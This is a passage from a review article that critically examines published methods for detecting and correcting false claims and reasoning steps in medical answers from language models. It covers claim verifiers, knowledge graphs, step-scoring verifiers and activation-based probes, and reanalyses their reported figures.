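Several models then judged the claims and snippets from memory. Iqbal and colleagues scored them by how well they detected false ones, using

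F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of flagged units that are really false and *R* is the share of false units that the model flags. These are the scores on the largest part of the data, 180 answers:

| Verifier | What it reads | Small claims | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The unit alone | 0.302 | 0.433 |
| GPT-5.4 | The unit, the question and the full answer | 0.475 | 0.475 |
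| GPT-4o | The unit alone | 0.328 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4o | The unit, the question and the full answer | 0.338 | 0.301 |

GPT-5.4 did best when it was given the full answer, and the size of the units then made no difference, evidently because it could recover the lost context by itself. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the full answer here, and on the 45 test answers its score for small claims fell from 0.382 to 0.222. The prompt told the models to use the answer only for interpretation, but the answer may still have biased the weaker model toward accepting its claims.

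Part of the advantage of snippets may come from the scoring. F1 rises when false units are more common, and 13.6% of the snippets were false, compared with between 6.5% and 10% of the small claims. A verifier that catches 60% of false units and wrongly flags 15% of true ones would have an F1 of about 0.36 if 8% of the units were false and 0.47 if 13.6% were. MedHallu, a set of short answers, avoids this problem because the team scored each answer as a whole. On that set, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 0.694 to 0.720 with snippets made by the team's program, though short answers also leave less to regroup.

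Still, a verifier can only judge whether a reason supports its conclusion if it gets both together, which is an argument for larger units regardless of these scores. Larger units also require fewer checks, but whether that saves money depends on the model that splits the answer. Checking snippets cost 19.1% more overall than checking small claims when GPT-5.4 did the splitting, and 34.1% less when the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B did.

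### Adding a knowledge graph

The false claim about aspirin and children is adapted from an example by Ji and colleagues. Their verifier checked the claim against a passage that described aspirin as effective against fever but warned against giving it to children with viral infections. The verifier assigned a probability of 0.93 that the passage supported the claim, apparently because it gave the warning too little weight.

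MedRAGChecker therefore also compares claims with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between drugs, diseases and genes. In the example, the graph connects aspirin to Reye's syndrome, and Reye's syndrome to children and viral infections. The system combines the two sources as

*P* = σ(*β* logit(*p*) + (1 − *β*) logit(*g*))

where *p* is the probability of support from the text, *g* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the claim fits the graph, and *β* sets the weight of the text. The logit of *x* is ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and σ turns the result back into a probability.

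In the published example, the graph lowers the support from 0.93 to 0.20. With equal weights, *g* would have to be about 0.005 to do this. The example instead gives the graph's score as −0.70, which the formula does not allow, so the example is probably an illustration and not real output. The formula might fail on this claim because it uses the best-matching link in the graph, which could well be the true link between aspirin and fever.

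Ji and colleagues tested the system on answers from four medical models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions from four datasets. GPT-4.1 split the answers into claims and labelled each one, and the team trained smaller models to imitate it at lower cost. Together, the smaller models matched 87.4% of GPT-4.1's labels, but their F1 for contradicted claims was only 0.41.

To test whether the graph helped, annotators judged claims on which it had changed the system's decision. Their labels agreed with the text-only verdict in 63.4% of cases and with the combined verdict in 69.8%, a small net benefit. Ji and colleagues also report that the graph corrected 31% of these decisions. If all three figures cover the same claims, the graph must have changed about 25% of the decisions from right to wrong (63.4 + 31 − 69.8). The system is also unreliable at matching claims to the graph. In a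 check of 100 matched claims, it identified the subject correctly in 78 and the object in 76, so at least 24 matches contained an error.

The choice of judge can affect the score far more than the graph does. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 96.2% of claims on PubMedQA, but to only 32.1% on MedRedQA, a set of patients' questions from Reddit. With three possible labels, two judges would agree about that often by guessing. In one model's answers to the Reddit questions, GPT-4.1 labeled 52.1% of the claims as contradicted by the evidence, while GPT-4o labeled 5.6% that way. Such scores mean little unless people have checked the judge on similar questions.

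### Correcting answers against guidelines

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested the whole procedure, including the corrections, and had medical experts judge the results. Their system, which runs on GPT-4o, first answers a question using guideline passages. It then splits the answer into claims, typically about seven, and fetches seven new passages for each. It labels each claim true or false, then rewrites and rechecks the false ones up to three times before rewriting the answer.

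The question also counts as a source. Otherwise the system could reject a correct case fact, such as the patient's age, because no guideline mentions it. The verifier has no label for insufficient evidence, so it must accept or reject each claim even when the passages are inconclusive.

The experts reviewed answers to 215 questions. The tumour-board cases come from meetings at which specialists decide on a cancer patient's treatment.

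| Questions | False claims caught | Flagged claims that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to design the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real tumour-board cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On questions that were not used to design it, the system missed about half of the false claims, but it still improved far more answers than it damaged. The largest gain was on the tumour-board cases, where 20 answers improved and three got worse. Vladika and colleagues think this is because no guideline contains a ready-made answer to such cases, which leaves more to correct. But one medically trained scientist judged the tumour-board answers under supervision, whereas four doctors rated the answers to the 60 cancer questions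 independently and blind.

The paper's abstract reports an 80% detection rate for hallucinations, or invented statements, but this is for MedGemma 27B on the questions used for design. GPT-4o caught between 25% and 50% of the invented statements in the three cancer sets. Each set contained only about four to eight, so catching one more would change these percentages considerably.

Corrections can also introduce errors. In the tumour-board cases, 17% of the true claims the system wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them. On the design questions, the figure was 44% with MedGemma and 50% with Llama 3 70B. The procedure also uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

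Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when these appeared as separate claims with links to guidelines. The links make checking easier, but greater trust could be harmful if clinicians stop looking for errors the system misses.

### Checks that consult no source

A cheaper method is to have the model review its own answer. In self-refine, a model criticises what it wrote and then rewrites it, without looking anything up. Vladika and colleagues compared this with their own method on AMEGA, a set of 135 questions about 20 patient cases that GPT-4o scored against 1,337 criteria for following guidelines:

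| Model | First answer | After fact-checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

GPT-4o did better with the method that used no source. This is weaker evidence against fact-checking than it seems, partly because an answer can score higher by covering more of the grading criteria. A model that revises freely can add missing content, while a fact-checker mostly changes existing claims. GPT-4o also graded its own answers. The small Llama model can recall less, which would explain why outside evidence helped it more.

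In another approach, the model answers verification questions from memory. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, tested a version of this with Qwen2.5-7B. The model answers an exam question, explains its reasoning and states its confidence. It then writes four questions about the facts it used and answers each one twice, once without its earlier reasoning and once with it. A program compares the words in each pair of answers. The new confidence is

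*S* = *C* × (1 − *I*)

where *C* is the original confidence and *I* is the share of pairs that disagree. If the model was 90% confident and one of the four pairs disagrees, its confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%.

On 250 MedQA questions, chosen mostly because simulated specialists disagreed about them, the model answered 54.4% correctly with an average confidence of 90%. The check lowered its average confidence to 42%, which left it too cautious on average, but halved the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.355 to 0.178.

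Martinez also measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With the check, this rate fell slightly, from 0.574 to 0.556, with declines on three of the four question sets. The check lowered the model's confidence overall but did not reliably lower it more for wrong answers than for right ones. When Martinez added the check to a group of four agents, accuracy on 250 MedMCQA questions fell from 46.8% to 44.0%, a difference of seven questions that could be due to chance.

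Such checks can miss false facts because the model that checks an answer has learned the same things as the model that wrote it. If a checker asked the model that wrongly ruled out Reiter's syndrome whether the disease causes psoriasis-like patches, the model would probably answer no again, whether or not it was shown its earlier reasoning. The two answers would agree, so the check would accept the false fact with full confidence.

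Using a different model helps only if it has learned different things. Most models train on much of the same public text, so they are likely to share its omissions, such as the contraindications missing from Wikipedia's drug articles. Let *s* be the share of the author's false claims that the checker has also learned as true, and *m* the share of the others that it misses for unrelated reasons. The total share missed is

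*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

If the checker shares half of the author's false beliefs (*s* = 50%) and misses 10% of the others (*m* = 10%), it will miss 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of all the false beliefs. These numbers are invented. Running the checker several times would reduce *m* but not *s*.

### An audit with current drug data

An outside source can correct a false belief even when the same model writes and checks the answer. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose once-correct answer is a drug that has since been banned. For example, the maker of the weight-loss drug lorcaserin withdrew it from the US market in 2020 because of a possible cancer risk. A model trained mostly on older texts could easily still recommend it.

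*Trust but Verify* reports that all the models tested often chose banned drugs in their default setup. The proposed system uses five agents, all running on one language model, and audits the safety of an answer after the model has written it. The audit uses current regulatory data and could stop an answer even when the model's memory favoured the banned drug. The paper reports that this reduced the rate at which models chose banned drugs by about 53% across the GPT-OSS, Llama-3 and Falcon-3 families.

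The average score rose from −0.25, the score for an unsafe recommendation, towards 0, the score for an appropriate refusal. The system therefore mainly learned to withhold bad answers rather than find good ones, but a patient who needs treatment still needs an alternative. A system that refused every question would score 0. Every question involves a banned drug, so the test can't measure how often the audit would block a drug that is still approved.

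Claims about drug approval suit this kind of check because the system can look them up in an official list. It must use the list for the right country, however. For example, doctors in Germany commonly prescribe the painkiller metamizole, which is not approved in the United States.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate verifier can produce more false alarms than real ones, because most claims in a typical answer are true. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them false. The verifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of false claims, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it passes 90% of true ones. On average it will produce

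- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alarms
- 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false alarms

Only 0.9 / 2.8 ≈ 32% of the claims the verifier flags are actually false. If all 20 claims were true and the verifier's mistakes were independent, the answer would pass with no flags only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time.

Raising the sensitivity to 99% would hardly help, since only 34% of the alarms would be real. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut false alarms to 0.19 per answer, and 83% of alarms would be real. But a verifier that flags fewer true claims usually catches fewer false ones too. When Vladika and colleagues gave their system no worked examples, 95% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 44% of the false claims. With four examples, it caught 78% of the false claims, but only 61% of the claims it flagged were false.

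*Med-V1* presents a three-billion-parameter model that rates how well an article's title and abstract support a claim, from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The model averaged about 73% accuracy on five test sets, about the same as GPT-5. In an audit of clinical guidelines, it flagged about 2,700 (5%) of the 57,000 pairs of statements and cited articles as contradictions.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged pairs and confirmed 32 as misattributions. The other pairs were flagged for reasons such as badly worded claims, details missing from the abstract, and mistakes by the model. Of the 32 misattributions, 17 concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the small trial it cited had found no lasting benefit.

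If 32% of all the flags were correct, the guidelines would contain about 860 such misattributions, or 1.5% of the pairs. This estimate is rough, partly because the sample contained equal numbers of strong and partial contradictions, and it leaves out misattributions the model failed to flag. A misattributed statement may still be true, since other studies could support it.

A one-in-three success rate is good enough for an editor, who can review 2,700 pairs instead of 57,000. But it is too low for a system that deletes or rewrites flagged claims before a patient sees them, because it would mostly change claims that were not false.

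### Does checking repeat the weaknesses of retrieval?

One objection to these methods is that they use retrieval to correct errors that retrieval may have caused. If the first search missed the relevant guideline, a second search of the same documents may miss it too.

One advantage of the second search is that a claim often names something the question left out. For example, the claim "cisplatin cross-links DNA" names a drug that the exam case about ringing in the ear never mentions. Vladika and colleagues found that searching again for each claim caught more false claims, with fewer false alarms, than reusing the original passages. If the claim is about the wrong drug, however, the new search will look for that drug, so the system must also check separately that the evidence concerns the right one.

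Finding evidence against a claim is harder than finding evidence for it, because a similarity search favours passages that resemble the claim, and passages that agree with it usually resemble it most. *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen*, by Sahoo and colleagues, describes a competition in which systems had to find PubMed articles that support or contradict a given sentence. Of the eight systems that human assessors examined, three found no valid contradicting evidence, and in the best one only 8.3% of the articles offered as contradictions were valid.

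The team's own system searched by keywords and kept only sentences containing negations, such as "no evidence of". It did well on a development set of 5,183 abstracts, but when it searched all of PubMed, only 5% of the contradictions it proposed were valid. Some of the sentences being checked may have had few real contradictions to find, which would lower every system's score. Even so, the results suggest that a verifier will often find only evidence that supports a claim.

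A low contradiction rate can be misleading. In another part of the competition, systems wrote their own answers with citations, and an automatic judge found that none of the citations in Sahoo and colleagues' answers contradicted the text. They attribute this to giving the model only supporting documents. But human assessors accepted the system's answers on 24 of 30 topics, the lowest result among the 17 systems they assessed.

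Searching does not always improve the verdicts either. Iqbal and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to five rounds of web and PubMed searches per snippet. On the test answers, its F1 was 0.497, compared with 0.491 without search. F1 rose to 0.552 when the system left out verdicts with less than 90% confidence, but this left only 61% of the snippets, which were probably the easier ones.

The objection is therefore largely right about broad searches of the medical literature. Checking works better against a small, current collection that is likely to contain the answer, such as a list of approved drugs or the guidelines for one disease. Even then, checking covers only the claims in the answer, so it would miss an omitted contraindication, as in the ciprofloxacin example. MedRAGChecker can list missing claims, but only by comparing the answer with a reference answer, and none exists for a new patient's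 question.

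## Checking each step while the model reasons

By the time a system checks a finished answer, the model has already built on any false claim. In the Doppler example, if the system had corrected the first false step before the model wrote the next one, it would have had one error to repair instead of three.

### What an early check gains and costs

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, studied where reasoning about medical images first goes wrong. An AI judge marked each sentence written by four models as valid or invalid. The "first failure point" is the position of the first invalid sentence divided by the total number of sentences, so a reasoning chain that first fails at the second of eight sentences scores 0.25. The earlier the first failure came, the more often the final answer was wrong. Among chains with wrong answers, those that failed early also had a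 larger share of invalid sentences afterwards.

This fits the idea that early errors spread, but harder questions could explain part of the pattern, as with the EPSC. The judge also accepted any step that helped reach the right answer, so a chain leading to a wrong answer was bound to contain more invalid steps.

Early checks have costs too. Every search takes time and may bring in a misleading passage, and every false alarm makes the model rewrite a step that was right. Let *p* be the share of flagged steps that are really false, *r* the chance that a rewrite corrects a false step, and *s* the chance that it spoils a true one. Rewriting does more good than harm only if

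*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *s*

If half of the flagged steps are false, rewriting helps as long as it corrects a larger share of the false steps than it spoils of the true ones. If a third are false, the share it corrects must be more than twice the share it spoils.

### PULSE: signs of error inside the model

PULSE, the search trigger that Zhao and colleagues tested on the JAMA and MedQA questions, uses the model's internal activity to look for false steps and does not compare the text with a source.

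A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. At each layer *l*, PULSE averages the vectors of all the tokens in a reasoning step into one vector, *h*(*l*). The sequence of these averages is the step's path through the model. Zhao and colleagues found that false steps had more erratic paths than true ones, especially from the middle layers onwards. The difference remained when they compared steps of similar length and layout.

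PULSE measures how far the path turns and how far it moves between neighbouring layers. The angle between the vectors at layers *a* and *b* is

θ(*a*, *b*) = arccos[ (*h*(*a*) · *h*(*b*)) / (|*h*(*a*)| |*h*(*b*)|) ]

If *s* and *e* are now the first and last layers used, the two features for each layer are

- angle: θ(*l*, *l* + 1) / θ(*s*, *e*)
- distance: |*h*(*l* + 1) − *h*(*l*)| / |*h*(*e*) − *h*(*s*)|

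Dividing by the total makes long and short paths comparable. The distance features add up to 1 for a straight path, and any detour raises the sum.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the team used layers 7 to 25, which gives 18 angles and 18 distances. A small neural network turns these 36 numbers into a probability that the step is false. The team trained it on the 4,348 labelled exam steps. It has about 13,000 parameters, compared with about seven billion in the language model.

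Detection scores here are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. ReProbe is an earlier detector that uses the layers' vectors directly.

| Detector | Qwen, MedMCQA | Qwen, biology | Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | Llama 3.1 8B, biology |
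|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.626 | 0.470 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| ReProbe | 0.735 | 0.679 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| PULSE | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

PULSE clearly beats the model's own uncertainty at detecting false steps, but it only barely beats ReProbe on the medical questions. It also flags many true steps. On MedMCQA with Qwen, it flagged 86% of the false steps, but only half of the steps it flagged were false. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 48% of the true steps. On the biology questions, it flagged 68% of the false steps and about 34% of the true ones.

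Zhao and colleagues interpret an erratic path as a sign that the model lacks stable knowledge of the fact. If they are right, PULSE may miss falsehoods that the model has learned thoroughly. For example, an outdated blood-pressure threshold that appears in thousands of training documents could produce a smooth path.

### From a flag to a rewritten step

When PULSE flags a step, the system runs a BM25 search using the step's content words. It inserts the best passage not yet used for that question, either before the question or just before the flagged step. The model then keeps the earlier steps, rewrites the flagged one and continues reasoning.

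These are the results with the passage placed before the question. The average number of searches per question is in brackets.

| Model and questions | No retrieval | Search at every step | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 57.0% | 85.3% (5.06) | 81.7% (2.75) |
| Qwen, JAMA cases | 50.3% | 53.9% (4.38) | 58.8% (3.00) |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 57.2% | 65.3% (5.34) | 63.1% (2.61) |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro biology | 72.5% | 72.8% (5.51) | 76.4% (2.62) |
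| Llama, MedMCQA | 62.0% | 87.7% (6.96) | 83.7% (2.05) |
| Llama, JAMA cases | 53.5% | 58.3% (6.76) | 57.8% (1.86) |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 53.8% | 62.2% (8.60) | 63.5% (2.36) |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro biology | 60.2% | 71.7% (8.29) | 70.6% (2.34) |

Averaged over the four sets, PULSE is about as accurate as searching at every step. It uses 72% fewer searches with Llama, which is the paper's headline figure, but only about 46% fewer with Qwen, mainly because Qwen writes fewer steps and so has fewer searches to save. Zhao and colleagues count searches but do not report how long an answer takes. Each flag takes more work than a search alone, because the model also has to rewrite the step.

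The large gains in accuracy depend on facts that GPT-5.1 wrote while it could see the correct answers. It also saw a model's chain of reasoning for each question and wrote the facts needed to support or correct each step. The JAMA collection contains 20,225 such statements for 1,511 questions, about 13 per question. Even after the team screened it, the collection was still tailored to these questions.

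In one published case, an eight-year-old girl has a membrane on each retina that looks spiky and projects forward into the eye, and the question asks what to do next. Qwen wrote that the significance of this pattern was unclear, and PULSE flagged the step. The search returned a close match, a statement that such membranes in neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disorder, often look spiky and project forward. Given the diagnosis, Qwen correctly chose a family history and genetic testing. An ordinary textbook search seems unlikely to return so close a match.

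On the same question, ReProbe flagged different steps, and the searches returned statements about the benefits of early surgery. Qwen then chose surgery, although the diagnosis had not been confirmed. A relevant passage can still mislead the model if it is retrieved at the wrong point in its reasoning.

To test how much the timing of searches matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced PULSE with a random trigger on the JAMA cases. Random timing raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.3% to 55.3% with 2.81 searches per question, while PULSE raised it to 58.8% with 3.00. About 5 points of the 8.5-point gain therefore came from having the facts available, and about 3.5 came from choosing when to search.

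The earlier comparison of search timings showed that most of the benefit disappears on public medical texts. PULSE did worse than no retrieval on the JAMA cases and only slightly better on MedQA. These results are more relevant to anyone deciding whether to use the method in a clinic.

### Models trained to score steps

A verifier can also judge a step by its text. A process reward model is a language model trained to score each reasoning step for correctness, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer. Med-PRM (Yun and colleagues, 2025) combined step-by-step scoring with medical retrieval. According to *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Med-PRM retrieves a set of documents once and uses the same set to score every step.

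*MedPRMBench* tests how well such verifiers work. Language models inserted 14 kinds of error into correct chains for 6,500 questions, and 86 hospital doctors reviewed the results. The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding false steps and one for recognising true ones.

| Verifier | False steps flagged | True steps accepted | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, given instructions only | 79.0% | about 75% | 75.4 |
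| QwQ-32B, given instructions only | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Meditron3-8B, given instructions only | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | about 40% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar chains | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |

The two approximate figures are estimates from the other published scores. Med-PRM found more false steps than GPT-5.4, but it apparently rejected more than half of the true ones. A system that rewrote every step Med-PRM flagged would rewrite most of a sound chain of reasoning.

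The Qwen3-8B verifier did much better after training on 6,870 other questions from the benchmark, and it raised a false alarm on only 2% of the intact chains. Without the doctors' corrections to the training data, the share of false steps it found was about 6.6 percentage points lower, and it raised false alarms on 5.6% of intact chains. But the verifier learned from errors that the same procedure had inserted, and mistakes that models make on their own may look different.

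The trained verifier found 97.5% of the steps with an altered number but only 67.2% of those in which a false medical fact had replaced a true one. It found 68.8% of the steps with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. These last two errors are omissions, so the text may contain no false sentence to detect. Adding examples of missing safety checks to the training data raised their detection by 20 percentage points, so training on more examples of the errors the verifier often misses could close part of the gap.

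Better step scores have so far improved final answers only slightly. In one experiment, three models each wrote 64 chains per question, and weighting each chain's vote by the verifier's scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Using only the chain with the best verifier score was usually less accurate than the simple vote. One reason may be that a chain with a false step can still reach the right answer. In one example from the benchmark, a chain includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis.

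### A verifier that searches

Med-PRM has to judge every step from documents chosen before it started, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Med-TIV can search while it judges. Med-TIV reads the question and a complete chain of reasoning, writes down what seems doubtful, and searches a collection of about 24 million passages from PubMed and textbooks. After reading the top three results, it can search again or give its verdict.

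The researchers trained Med-TIV with reinforcement learning on reasoning chains labelled only as right or wrong, so nobody had to label individual steps. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the required format. Before each round of training, the researchers discarded chains on which its repeated attempts all succeeded or all failed, because these would have provided no training signal.

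In one published example, the cisplatin question, a model attributed the patient's hearing loss to taxanes, a different group of cancer drugs, and chose over-stabilising microtubules as its answer. The verifier, Med-TIV, used its background knowledge that doctors often treat this cancer with cisplatin, searched for the drug's side effects, and correctly rejected the model's reasoning. But the search did not establish the key fact that this patient had probably received cisplatin, which came from the verifier's background knowledge. The verifier also added a false premise, that free radicals are not commonly associated with hearing damage, although they are a leading explanation of how cisplatin causes it.

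On MedQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.0% of the questions correctly with a single chain. A majority vote among up to 32 chains raised this to 66.4%, and counting only the chains that Med-TIV accepted raised it to 75.3%. Med-PRM reached 70.0% with the same collection of documents. Med-TIV helped the stronger Qwen2.5-32B much less, raising its score from 75.3% with a simple vote to 76.0%.

Little of the gain comes from searching. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. For AlphaMed, a medical model of the same size, search added 1.0 point. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge that the verifier may already have learned, so search could matter more for new drugs and rare diseases, though this test can't show whether it does.

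Med-TIV also evaluates the reasoning chain as a whole, after the model has finished writing it. Its written criticism may identify the faulty step, but it comes too late to prevent the next step from relying on that error. A system could run the same verifier after every step, but this would require many more searches and a longer wait.

### Rewarding good use of evidence

Another approach is to train the reasoning model itself to look for evidence and judge it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FaithMed*, with rewards based on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the decision. With clinicians' help, they wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria, then automatically merged and pruned them to 15.

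During training, an AI judge scores each step only on the criteria that fit it. A step that searches is scored on acquiring evidence, for example, and a step that follows a search on appraising and applying what came back. The total learning signal for step *k* is

*A*(*k*) = *A*(outcome) + 0.05 × *A*(process, *k*)

The first term measures how much better the final answer was than those from the model's other attempts at the same question, and it is the same for every step in the chain. The second compares each step with other steps where the model had similar evidence. A sensible search can therefore earn some credit even if the final answer is wrong.

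Averaged over seven sets of medical questions, this training improved both of the small Qwen3 models:

| Training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, but able to search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Right answers, plus one process score for the whole chain | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Right answers, plus a score for each step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

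Most of the improvement came from scoring each step separately. When the whole chain shared one score, an early search could lose credit because of a careless sentence near the end. FaithMed scored an average of 5.8 points higher than training on answers alone, but for the larger model more than half of the gain came from a single set of medical calculations. On the MMLU-Pro health questions, the larger model scored 2.6 points lower with FaithMed.

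The reasoning improved too, although it remained far from thorough. The larger model's score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100, and its score for assessing the decision from 9.0 to 19.1.

The criteria reward careful use of the retrieved text, but that text may be out of date. In one case that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four skin patches. The FaithMed model appraised and applied its evidence as the criteria ask. It correctly classified the case as the milder form and, citing its passages, recommended two drugs instead of three. But in 2018 the World Health Organization recommended the same three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for the milder one, so the model's recommendation was out of date.

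Jung and colleagues instead train models to avoid early mistakes. When an answer is wrong, their method penalises each invalid step in proportion to

exp(1 − (*k* − 1)/(*K* − 1))

which is about 2.7 for the first step and 1 for the last. In their tests on medical images, the share of early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. The average accuracy of the best model rose only from 26.7% to 30.7%, so most answers were still wrong even when the reasoning no longer went wrong so early.

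### Steering the model in mid-sentence

*SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SingProbe-Med, which uses the model's internal activity, as PULSE does, but makes a new judgement after every token rather than at the end of a step. It estimates whether the text is making a medical recommendation, whether the answer is heading towards harm, and whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens or has just appeared.

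If these signals are strong enough, the system brings in a second copy of the model, which the team has deliberately trained to make mistakes such as wrong doses and missed contraindications. It then favours words that the original model likes more than the flawed copy does. For each plausible next word, the new score is

(1 + α) × original score − α × flawed copy's score

In an example with invented scores, the original model is generating how often to take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. It gives "daily" a score of 2.0 and "weekly" 1.8, while the flawed copy gives them 3.0 and 1.0. With α = 2, "daily" falls to 0 and "weekly" rises to 3.4, so the model outputs "weekly", the safe frequency. This process doesn't check any source. It works only if the original model already gives the right word a reasonably high score, and it can make the answer worse if the flawed copy scores the right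 word above the wrong one.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters:

| Outcome | Steering until the risk signal passes | Steering for at most 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Wrong answers that became safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Safe answers that became wrong or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |

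The system repairs a share of the wrong answers and spoils a share of the safe ones, so its net effect depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the longer version would make about 13 of them safe and spoil about 17 of the other 900. It would repair more answers than it spoils only if more than about 13% were wrong at the start. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because some of the spoiled answers only became uncertain. The test also seems to have used mostly risky answers, and the system might intervene less often in ordinary use. On HealthBench, a set of general health conversations, it intervened in only 4.7% of cases.

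The trigger also often fires late or not at all. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of harmless answers, it caught 51.7% of the harmful ones, and with a 1% limit it caught 12.0%. In about 45% of the harmful answers where it did intervene, it first did so after the error had become recognisable. PULSE can replace a false step, but SingProbe-Med changes only later text, so the error stays unless the model later corrects it.

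SingProbe-Med adds little time to an answer. An ordinary answer took 37.3 seconds on average. Cui and colleagues estimate that monitoring adds less than 0.1 seconds, and a 64-token intervention about 1.8 seconds more. Running both copies of the model throughout took 60.9 seconds.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model's internals | Labels for training | Outside source during use |
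|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | Yes | Steps marked true or false | Yes |
| Step-scoring verifiers | No | Steps marked true or false | Med-PRM uses one; the verifier trained on MedPRMBench does not |
| Med-TIV | No | Whole chains marked right or wrong | Yes |
| FaithMed | Yes, to train the model | Correct answers and an AI judge's scores for steps | Yes |
| SingProbe-Med | Yes | Harmful and harmless answers, with the place of the error | No |

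A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see or change its internals, so it can use only the separate verifiers. These need the model's written reasoning, and some providers show only a summary. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use any of the methods, but it would have to train a new detector whenever it changed the model.

AI models wrote most of the labels used here, so labels are a smaller obstacle than they seem. It is harder to get a current collection of documents that contains the needed fact, and PULSE helped little without one. SingProbe-Med and the verifier trained on MedPRMBench don't need documents, but everything they accept remains unverified.

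The methods could also work together. About half of the MedMCQA steps that PULSE flagged with Qwen were true, and the system had the model rewrite every flagged step. A verifier could instead search for evidence on each flagged step and leave the true ones unchanged, checking far fewer steps than if it examined the whole chain. None of these studies tests that combination.

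## Measuring the errors in clinical settings

PULSE, Med-TIV and FaithMed raised scores on exam questions. A hospital that wants to use such a system needs to know how often its answers would lead to worse care, and the share of right answers is a poor guide to that. It is only one of four things an evaluation can measure:

- whether the final answer is correct
- whether the claims in the response are true
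- whether the system met its clinical obligations, meaning the checks a careful doctor makes before accepting a diagnosis or treatment, such as ruling out a dangerous alternative
- whether the patient comes to harm

Any two of these can come apart. Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A model might respond in any of these ways:

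| What comes apart | The model's response |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, false claim | It diagnoses the clot but adds that such clots always show on a chest X-ray |
| Correct answer, unmet obligation | It diagnoses the clot from her breathlessness alone, without asking for a scan or considering a heart attack |
| Correct answer, harm | It diagnoses the clot and recommends a standard blood thinner, although her record mentions a recent brain haemorrhage |
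| True claims, unmet obligation | It gives accurate advice about asthma and never considers a clot |
| False claim, no harm | It overstates how common these clots are, which changes nothing about her care |
| Obligations met, harm | It orders the right scan and rules out a heart attack, then recommends ten times the correct dose |

*Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* examined 75 chatbot answers about rectal prolapse. Experts found no substantive factual errors or harmful recommendations, but 6 of the 50 answers they could assess for omissions left out something critical. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* found factual errors in 16 of 120 answers. Only 7 of the 120 posed any safety risk, which clinicians rated as low in every case, so at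 least 9 of the 16 inaccurate answers posed none.

### Right diagnoses on wrong grounds

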